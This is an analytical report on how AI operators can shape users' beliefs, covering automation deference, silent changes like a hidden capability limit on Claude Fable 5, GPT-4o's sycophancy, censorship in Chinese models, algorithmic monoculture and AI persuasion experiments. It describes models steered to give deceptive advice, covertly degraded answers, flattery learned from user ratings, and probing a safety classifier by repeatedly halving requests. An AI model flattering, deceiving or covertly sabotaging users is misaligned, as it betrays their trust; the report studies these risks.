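An assistant can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise decline. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that the AI model they used nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first study, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people with access to it. In a later study, access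 reduced the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten for a wrong one raised the share correct among people with AI to 17 percent, still well below the 33 percent among people without AI who were offered the same payments. When the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as it does above many search results, hardly anyone declined.

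These experiments used puzzles and trivia, with little or no money at stake. Jones and colleagues also excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up, so their figures describe people who cannot check the answers. Someone deciding about a pension has much more to lose and can read the fee tables. The ten-cent payments made people more careful, and larger stakes would presumably do more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier work that found the opposite error, in which some users rejected predictions from models far more accurate than people. The first premise therefore holds for many users much of the time, and more often when they feel unsure, which is usually why they asked.

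### Whether explanations and practice help

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the obvious remedy of having the system explain itself made people somewhat more willing to agree, with no sign that it helped anyone tell good advice from bad. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. This fits what Jones and colleagues found with bare hints, since a model can produce a fluent case for a wrong answer too.

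Links to sources seem to do better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, and so did questions designed to make them reason about what they had read. But sources and explanations also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Users also tend to give lower ratings to designs that force them to think, so a company that competes on user satisfaction has some reason to leave those designs out.

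The closest thing to training in these experiments is practice with immediate correction, which worked within four questions. Such correction is hard to get in ordinary life. A programmer finds out in minutes whether the code runs, but a saver may wait twenty years to learn whether she should have moved her money, and even then she won't know how much of the result came from the advice and how much from the stock market.

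### What checking costs, and why deferring can be rational

Economists call this sort of product a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A shopper can judge a shirt's colour before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it, but a driver whose mechanic replaces a part can't tell whether the old part was worn out, since the car runs well either way. The seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair, and can do too much work, do too little, or charge for work it never did.

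Competition alone doesn't reliably fix this. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested it in 2011 with 936 people in a laboratory market where only the sellers knew what each buyer needed. Competition lowered prices, but it did not make the market work better unless sellers were liable for providing too little. Making them liable helped a great deal. A laboratory market differs greatly from the market for AI assistants, but the result counts against the hope that competition between AI companies will by itself keep their advice honest on matters that users can't judge.

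Relying on a system without understanding it can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Hardwig concluded that refusing to defer is often irrational, because someone who insisted on checking everything herself would have fewer and less well-founded beliefs.

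Shaw and Nave's results support the same point. Access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when the assistant was wrong. At those rates, people gain on average from consulting any assistant that is right more than 37.5 percent of the time (15 divided by 40), and current assistants do far better than that on most questions. Deferring to them is therefore sensible, which is why an operator could exploit it. The pension company can give excellent answers about tax and retirement dates and slant only the ones about leaving. The customer's good experience with the other answers gives her a reason to trust the slanted ones.

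Hardwig's defence also requires the user to have reason to trust the expert's competence and honesty. A patient taking a medicine can rely on drug trials, a licensed pharmacist and the courts. She understands no more chemistry than Bayer's customers did in 1900, but someone responsible for checking the medicine has done so. The discussion of the fourth premise considers whether AI users have anything equivalent.

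The best argument against the second premise is that checking has become very easy. A user can paste one assistant's answer into another and ask what is wrong with it. That would probably work for the pension question, because a rival assistant has no instruction to avoid comparing charges. It works less well if both assistants run on the same developer's model, and it doesn't help anyone who never thinks to ask. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which people with AI access checked facts significantly less when they answered medical questions, and another in which shoppers using an AI search tool tended to take the first answer they got. So users could check the answers to many questions, and the second premise is closer to true if it means only that they don't.

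### Altering a system to a purpose

The experiments are also evidence for the third premise. Shaw and Nave steered their assistant with hidden instructions, much as a deployer does with a system prompt, and did not have to change the model's weights. Switching between two sets of instructions changed people's accuracy from about 71 percent to 31 percent, which on Dahl's measure is a power of 0.40 over whether they got a puzzle right. Jones and colleagues also steered a model this way, using OpenAI's ordinary API and a model they had no part in building.

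The researchers had to justify the deception to the model, though. Their prompt said that participants had consented to being deceived temporarily and would have everything explained afterwards. A deployer who couldn't truthfully say this might get a refusal, or would have to lie to the model as well as to users. The assistant also had difficulty defending some wrong positions coherently. A designer or operator can remove some of these obstacles through training, but OpenAI admits that training its own models doesn't always produce the behaviour it wanted. The third premise is therefore strongest for simple aims, such as leaving a subject out or recommending one product, and weaker for subtle aims that have to work across millions of different conversations.

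### Volkswagen and the chance of being caught

A carmaker has gained power from its customers' ignorance, even though cars are the standard example of harmless ignorance. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars were advertised as clean diesel, and owners couldn't see the gas or detect the deception by driving carefully. Volkswagen could therefore decide how much the cars polluted, against what most owners would have wanted.

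Outsiders with measuring equipment could detect the excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test several diesel cars on ordinary roads, and they published their results in 2014. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall, and Californian regulators tested the cars again. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The affair eventually cost it more than 30 billion dollars.

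The fourth premise held for about seven years and then failed. Drivers relied on official testers to protect them, so their own ignorance of engines hardly mattered. The company got round the testers because it knew what the test looked like and the testers didn't know about the software.

A hosted assistant is harder to catch than Volkswagen's cars in some ways and easier in others. The West Virginia engineers had the car and could drive it without Volkswagen watching, whereas an assistant's operator receives every test question and can see which account sent it. There is also a legal limit for nitrogen oxides, but no comparable limit on how favorably an assistant may describe its owner's funds. However, anyone with an account can test an assistant in an afternoon, and thousands of researchers and journalists do. They can detect some altered models by comparing answers to the same questions,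 and employees can also reveal what was changed.

The importance of "in time" depends on whether the harm can be compensated afterward. Volkswagen bought back cars, and a court could order a pension company to compensate savers, but nobody can compensate voters if a slanted assistant changed the outcome of an election.

The people who would have to find and punish abuse are also not the ones who suffer from it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are opinions about risk in general, and the study has no data on how often anyone gets caught. But this mismatch between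 responsibility and vulnerability is a familiar reason for doing too little, and Saeri and colleagues describe it as a form of moral hazard.

### What the companies disclose

Inspectors need information about AI systems, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best overall picture of what AI companies make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle.

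The fall since 2024 is less dramatic than it looks because the index became harder to score well on. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. The companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of those the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. IBM's score suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, though IBM may have less to hide because it sells mainly to businesses and put the entire cost of its model at 10 million dollars.

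For a deployer such as the pension company, the details matter more than the average. All 13 companies publish a change log and their terms of use, and they did fairly well on describing how their models should behave, averaging 67 percent. But Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so their customers may struggle to tell which version they are using. Companies met only 15 percent of the indicators on the properties of their training data and 25 percent of those on how people use the model. None gave detailed statistics on how much their models are used. Outsiders therefore have very little information about a model's effects on people, even though they can read a good deal about its intended behavior.

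The scores describe each company's main model as of May 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models. The scores also measure how much companies disclose rather than how well users understand the models. The woman with the pension won't read a hundred-item report, so if transparency protects her, it does so by giving a journalist or a regulator a starting point for an investigation.

### What operators learn about their users

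Operators learn a great deal about the people who use their systems. Users may tell an assistant about a debt, a symptom or a plan to resign, often in more detail than they would type into a search engine. A 2025 study of ChatGPT that Jones and colleagues cite found that most messages ask for information or practical guidance and that 30 percent relate to paid work. Anthropic, which Wan and colleagues call a leader in transparency about usage data, has published aggregate findings from a million consumer conversations but not the conversations themselves.

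Companies keep users' chats for very different lengths of time. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. In August 2025 Anthropic told its consumer users that it would keep new chats for up to five years if they allowed training on them and for 30 days if they didn't. A court can override a company's published period. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, and the order stood until September.

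Companies use these records to train models, fix faults and catch abuse, all of which can benefit users. Some uses are more commercial. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see.

Conversation records also bear on the four premises because they let an operator measure how a change affects users, the knowledge that mattered in the case of the unpredictable model. In principle, they could also show which users ask for sources, push back or accept the first answer, so an operator could slant its advice only for people unlikely to notice. That would be much harder to catch than Volkswagen's software, because a tester who checks answers carefully would look like the users who get honest ones. None of the studies here found an operator doing this, but with so little disclosure about usage, it would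 have been hard to detect.

Large customers can often negotiate shorter data retention or a ban on training, but the saver on the website can't. Two companies may hold a copy of her conversation, including one she has never heard of.

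## Changing a system's behaviour without telling its users

An operator makes a silent change when it alters a system's behaviour without telling the users, who cannot easily notice. The best-documented case concerns Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model whose classifiers sent some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also planned to weaken the model's answers to certain questions about building AI without telling the people who asked.

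### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the plan on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Fable 5 would give worse answers to requests flagged as aimed at developing frontier models, such as building pre-training software, spreading training across many machines, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Flagged biology questions, by contrast, would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would be notified.

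Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text before the model reads it, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Steering vectors act inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the incoming text into a long list of numbers, h, and the operator can add a fixed list v to it, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers typically find a useful v by comparing the numbers a model produces for two kinds of text, such as careful and careless code. Adding the difference pushes the output towards one kind. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small set of extra weights, which the operator can switch on for flagged requests and leave off for others. All three methods can leave the main weights untouched, so a fingerprint of the model file wouldn't reveal them.

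These methods are hard to limit to their intended effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused the model's reasoning to fail repeatedly, with what the company calls apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in such failures in the version it launched.

It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. These figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected roughly three in ten of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI laboratories probably send much more than average, which would lower the proportion.

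Anthropic said it feared, on safety grounds, speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a developer could choose to break them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later also cited national security. For example, the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips. Such a limit also hampers commercial rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

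### Two days of criticism, and the reversal

The policy drew a backlash within hours, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from people who seldom agree with one another. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies hype safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, took the policy as Anthropic telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

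Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that other critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model properly. A researcher who tested how well Fable 5 could help train other models might have tested the weakened version and published its score as the full model's.

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to switch flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as it did for biology. In the revised card's changelog, Anthropic dates the new description to 11 June and notes that an earlier version described different safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Few users can have seen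 a notice before 12 June, when Anthropic suspended the model on a government order.

Several press accounts got the case wrong. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation, or training a rival model on Fable 5's outputs. But Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), stated that requests suspected of distillation would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would be told. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the first version quietly switched users to a weaker model, although the original passage stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

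Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* makes a more consequential mistake. It reports that researchers noticed the odd behaviour themselves and found nothing about it in the documentation, when in fact they read about it on page 13 of the documentation. If Engadget were right, outsiders would have caught a hidden limit by testing within a day or so, which would be very reassuring. Its version is partly right, because the launch post offered to discuss each new safeguard in turn but left this one out, so a customer who read only that post wouldn't have known about it.

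### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic's defence, which Willison quotes in his second post, was that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker learns from each notice that his last wording triggered the classifier. If a single word is responsible, he can find it by repeatedly halving the request and checking which half still triggers the notice. Ten such tests will find one word among about a thousand. With a hidden limit, he has to judge each time whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be, which takes expertise and many repetitions. A visible classifier therefore needs a wide margin, so some harmless requests trigger it too. The biology filter, which was visible from the beginning, had such a wide margin that Understanding AI's writer was downgraded for asking Fable 5 "What is protein?"

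So the hidden version really might have interfered with fewer people. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this and still thinks the choice was a bad mistake. If a limit touches 0.03 percent of requests but a tenth or a half of organisations worry that it touches theirs, every odd answer about machine learning becomes suspect. He would rather see ten times as many visible downgrades. (His percentages for the worried organisations are illustrations, and nobody has surveyed them.)

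Thezvi also objects that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, since post-training shapes what a model avoids. That seems correct, and it makes it hard to say which hidden changes are unacceptable. But a weakened answer does damage that a refusal doesn't. An engineer who is refused help asks someone else, but one who gets a plausible but inferior design for a training system may spend a month building it.

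A company can keep the details of a safeguard secret and still tell users when it affects them. A bank doesn't publish its rules for spotting fraud, but it tells a customer when it has blocked her card. Anthropic's revised arrangement is roughly similar in that it keeps the details of the classifier secret but lets users see the result. It is also hard to argue that the danger required more secrecy, because Anthropic had chosen visible limits for biology and cybersecurity, where it believed misuse could do serious damage.

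### Why known cases can't be counted

The public learned of Fable 5's limit because the company disclosed it. Finding it from outside would have been difficult. If a tester's requests resembled ordinary traffic, about one in 3,300 would have triggered the limit, so the tester would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of triggering it even once, and would then have had to recognise that answer as deliberately weak.

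A better-informed tester would ask only about training AI models, but he would need something to compare the answers with. Mythos 5 has the same weights and fewer safeguards, but it went only to a small group of trusted partners. Perhaps the best he could do is write each task twice, once openly and once disguised as something harmless, and check whether the open version consistently got worse answers. This could work, but only if he already suspected that particular subject.

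Outside testing is better at showing that a system has changed than at showing what the change was. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, three months apart, whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had quietly made the model less capable, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. The older version tended to call every number prime and the newer one to call every number composite, so neither had shown much ability to tell primes from composites. The test was evidence of a change in behaviour, but not of a decline in skill or of anyone's intention.

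The number of disclosed cases is therefore very weak evidence of the total number. We would know of one case if companies had two hidden limits and disclosed half of them, but also if they had a hundred and disclosed one in a hundred. Other companies may also have learned from the reaction to Fable 5 to leave such paragraphs out, although an employee could always reveal what the company omitted. Even in this case, the revised card no longer contains the list of methods or the 0.03 percent estimate, which survive because bloggers copied them.

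User complaints aren't a reliable way to detect undisclosed changes. Goldman recalls that developers accused Anthropic earlier in 2026 of quietly making changes that worsened Claude Code. Such complaints can be right, but people also complain when a model happens to give them several bad results in a row, or when they start giving it harder tasks.

### A change nobody intended: GPT-4o in April 2025

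Users notice a change if it is large and reaches everyone. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and users posted screenshots of it applauding absurd business ideas or praising someone for giving up medication. OpenAI edited the system prompt on 27 April to restrain the model, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

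OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). During post-training, a model gets a numerical reward for each answer, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believed the addition had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched it anyway.

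Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result, so no one's will prevailed over the users' in Weber's sense. The episode resembles the case of the pension company that keeps a retrained model because more savers stay. OpenAI released the version that its trial users appeared to like, without seeing that they liked it partly because it flattered them. If the flattery had been milder, the version would probably have done just as well in the trial, and far fewer people would have complained.

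OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and few users could name the other changes. The public noticed the flattery for themselves, and OpenAI published its account of how it happened a week later.

### A change required by a state: political omissions in Chinese models

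Chinese law requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that might subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard turned this into tests. Providers had to maintain at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, the latter on subjects such as China's political system and history. When tested on a sample from each set, the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first and no more than 5 percent of the second. The 5 percent limit gives providers a reason to train their models to answer such questions acceptably instead of refusing. Users will find it much harder to recognise an acceptable answer as censorship than a refusal.

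In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and to contain more factual errors.

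This doesn't by itself prove that anyone ordered each omission, because a model trained on a censored internet will have gaps even if its designer adds none. But Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models also withheld more than non-Chinese models did when asked in English, a language with plenty of uncensored text. This is evidence that the training data isn't the whole explanation.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), by Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara, provides more direct evidence. It compares the visible chain of thought of DeepSeek's R1 model with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or reworded. The omissions included references to government accountability and to citizens organising. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the material was already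 in the model's reasoning. The same method wouldn't work on the OpenAI models that show at most a summary of their reasoning.

A Chinese company can't respond to user complaints as Anthropic and OpenAI did and stay in business, because the government imposed the rule. Outsiders can remove some of the censorship, though, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Anyone who downloads the original still gets its omissions, and most deployers have no reason to test a customer-service assistant on Chinese politics.

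### How one change reaches many products

How far a change spreads depends on which part of the system is changed. Editing an assistant's standing instructions, as xAI did with Grok in 2025, affects people who use that assistant. Retraining a model can also affect every company that rents it. In the earlier example of six brands on one developer's model, any users who noticed would see six unrelated brands change at about the same time.

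Deployers can partly protect themselves by specifying a dated version of a model. Many developers offer these alongside a general name that automatically switches users to the newest version. A pension company that specifies a dated version can test the next one before switching. This protection ends when the developer retires the dated version, and it covers only the weights, so the developer can still change its classifiers.

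With open weights, a change spreads only when deployers install the new release or other developers build their own models on it. Those models may have new names but still contain a fault or omission from the original, and so bring it into products whose makers never knew about it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, examines what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if no disaster strikes and the algorithm is more accurate than each human it replaces.

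In the model, two firms rank the same applicants and hire one each. The firm that picks first hires the top applicant on its list, and the other hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its own list. To see how this can go wrong, suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. Each firm's human recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 25 percent, and the two recruiters err independently. Both firms can buy a more accurate algorithm, which ranks her first 55 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 20 percent. Which firm picks first is random. The table shows one firm's probability of hiring her.

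| | The rival uses its own recruiter | The rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its own recruiter | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm improves its chance of hiring her by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40.0 percent chance of hiring her, compared with 40.6 percent if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that she gets a job falls from 81.25 to 80 percent.

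When two firms hire in turn, a human recruiter at the second firm takes a fresh look at an applicant the first firm missed. If the firms share an algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list. If the algorithm has ranked the applicant last, which it does 20 percent of the time, both firms miss her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example. For a broad class of ranking errors and any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt to their joint loss. The loss in the example is small, however, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. One that put the excellent applicant in the top two places 85 percent of the time would leave everybody better off. Their theorem establishes that competition between firms won't reliably preserve variety where variety is useful, but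 not how often it fails to do so in real hiring.

Applicants have more at stake than a slightly lower average. Imagine ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10 percent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion, and there aren't that many people on Earth. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and the average applicant suffers one wrong rejection in both. With the shared model, though, a tenth of applicants take all the rejections and can't get a job anywhere on the list.

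Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Suppose the ten employers buy ten different models, but all ten are biased against some feature, such as a long gap in employment, and this bias causes half of each model's errors. Then 5 percent of suitable applicants would be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 percent if all the employers used the same model.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

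Evidence suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. The larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them, which is more worrying for anyone who counts on competition.

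Some of this overlap may arise only because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as they are for people taking an exam. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues tried to adjust for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, and they also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies, but the reported trend gives no reason to expect today's models to differ more.

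In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found that all the available systems failed on the same input more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one system improved, it seldom improved on the inputs that all the others also got wrong. Switching to another seller therefore does not help a person whose speech every system misunderstands.

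Monoculture also has benefits. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a large labour market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) and found that a common algorithm matches more applicants with their first choice of employer. An applicant whom the algorithm favours gets offers from every employer and can take the best one. A common algorithm also reduces the advantage of sending out many applications, because every employer judges an applicant the same way. But employers hire weaker applicants under the ordinary kinds of error that the model assumes.

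Different companies' models can make similar mistakes without anybody being in control. If five companies' models share a prejudice because they learned from much the same text, none of the five can remove it from the others' products or exploit it there. By contrast, a developer whose model is used by all ten employers can decide at the next retraining which applicants make up the unlucky tenth. Shared mistakes do weaken one defence against that developer, because a second opinion from a rival assistant is unlikely to expose a mistake that both models make.

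## Influence on what users believe and choose

An operator gains little from a hidden change to an assistant unless the change affects what users believe or do. Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly shown that assistants can affect both, at least for a while. It is much less clear how much of the effect remains outside paid studies.

The pension company could use its assistant to influence a customer in four ways. It could have the assistant argue openly that she should stay, slightly favour staying in every answer, avoid mentioning that rivals charge less, or show her a particular fund because the fund's manager paid for the placement. Her chance of noticing differs among the four, as does the evidence on each, though critics tend to call them all manipulation.

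### Assistants told to persuade

Users can usually tell when an assistant is arguing with them, but they find it harder to tell who chose the position it argues for or whether its factual claims are true.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Frontier models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

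Post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equally large, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points, while using ten times the computing power of the largest models would add only an estimated 1.6 points. The more persuasive version's claims were also accurate less often, by about 12.5 percentage points. An update can therefore make an assistant more persuasive and less accurate under the same product name, whether or not the company intended it.

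Giving a model a participant's views, or training it on such data, added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect. This counts against the idea that stored conversations are the main source of persuasive power, although an operator with years of someone's conversations knows more about that person than these researchers knew about their participants.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with competitive debaters and people who persuade for a living. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes, and were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they chose the questions. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions compared with a non-political chat.

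| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still finished about four points behind it.

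The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

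A further experiment with 2,888 people measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

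These effects may not concentrate power. Anyone with an account can ask a model to argue a case, and a small charity may gain more from a cheap, skilled advocate than a party that already employs hundreds. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's API, so their method still depended on a large company.

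Suppliers also have an advantage that equal access doesn't remove. According to the 2026 study, if both sides in a referendum use the same model, its designer can favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A campaigner would notice a refusal, but might not notice slightly weaker arguments for her side.

### Slant in ordinary use

Most people ask an assistant what something means or let it finish a sentence, rather than asking it to argue with them. A slant in that kind of help is harder to notice because nobody seems to be trying to persuade them.

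*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others saw suggested sentences from an assistant secretly instructed to favour one side. In a survey immediately afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The shifts in either direction were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small.

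Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those whose view the suggestions supported said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those whose view they contradicted.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people on more divisive subjects. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting by people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

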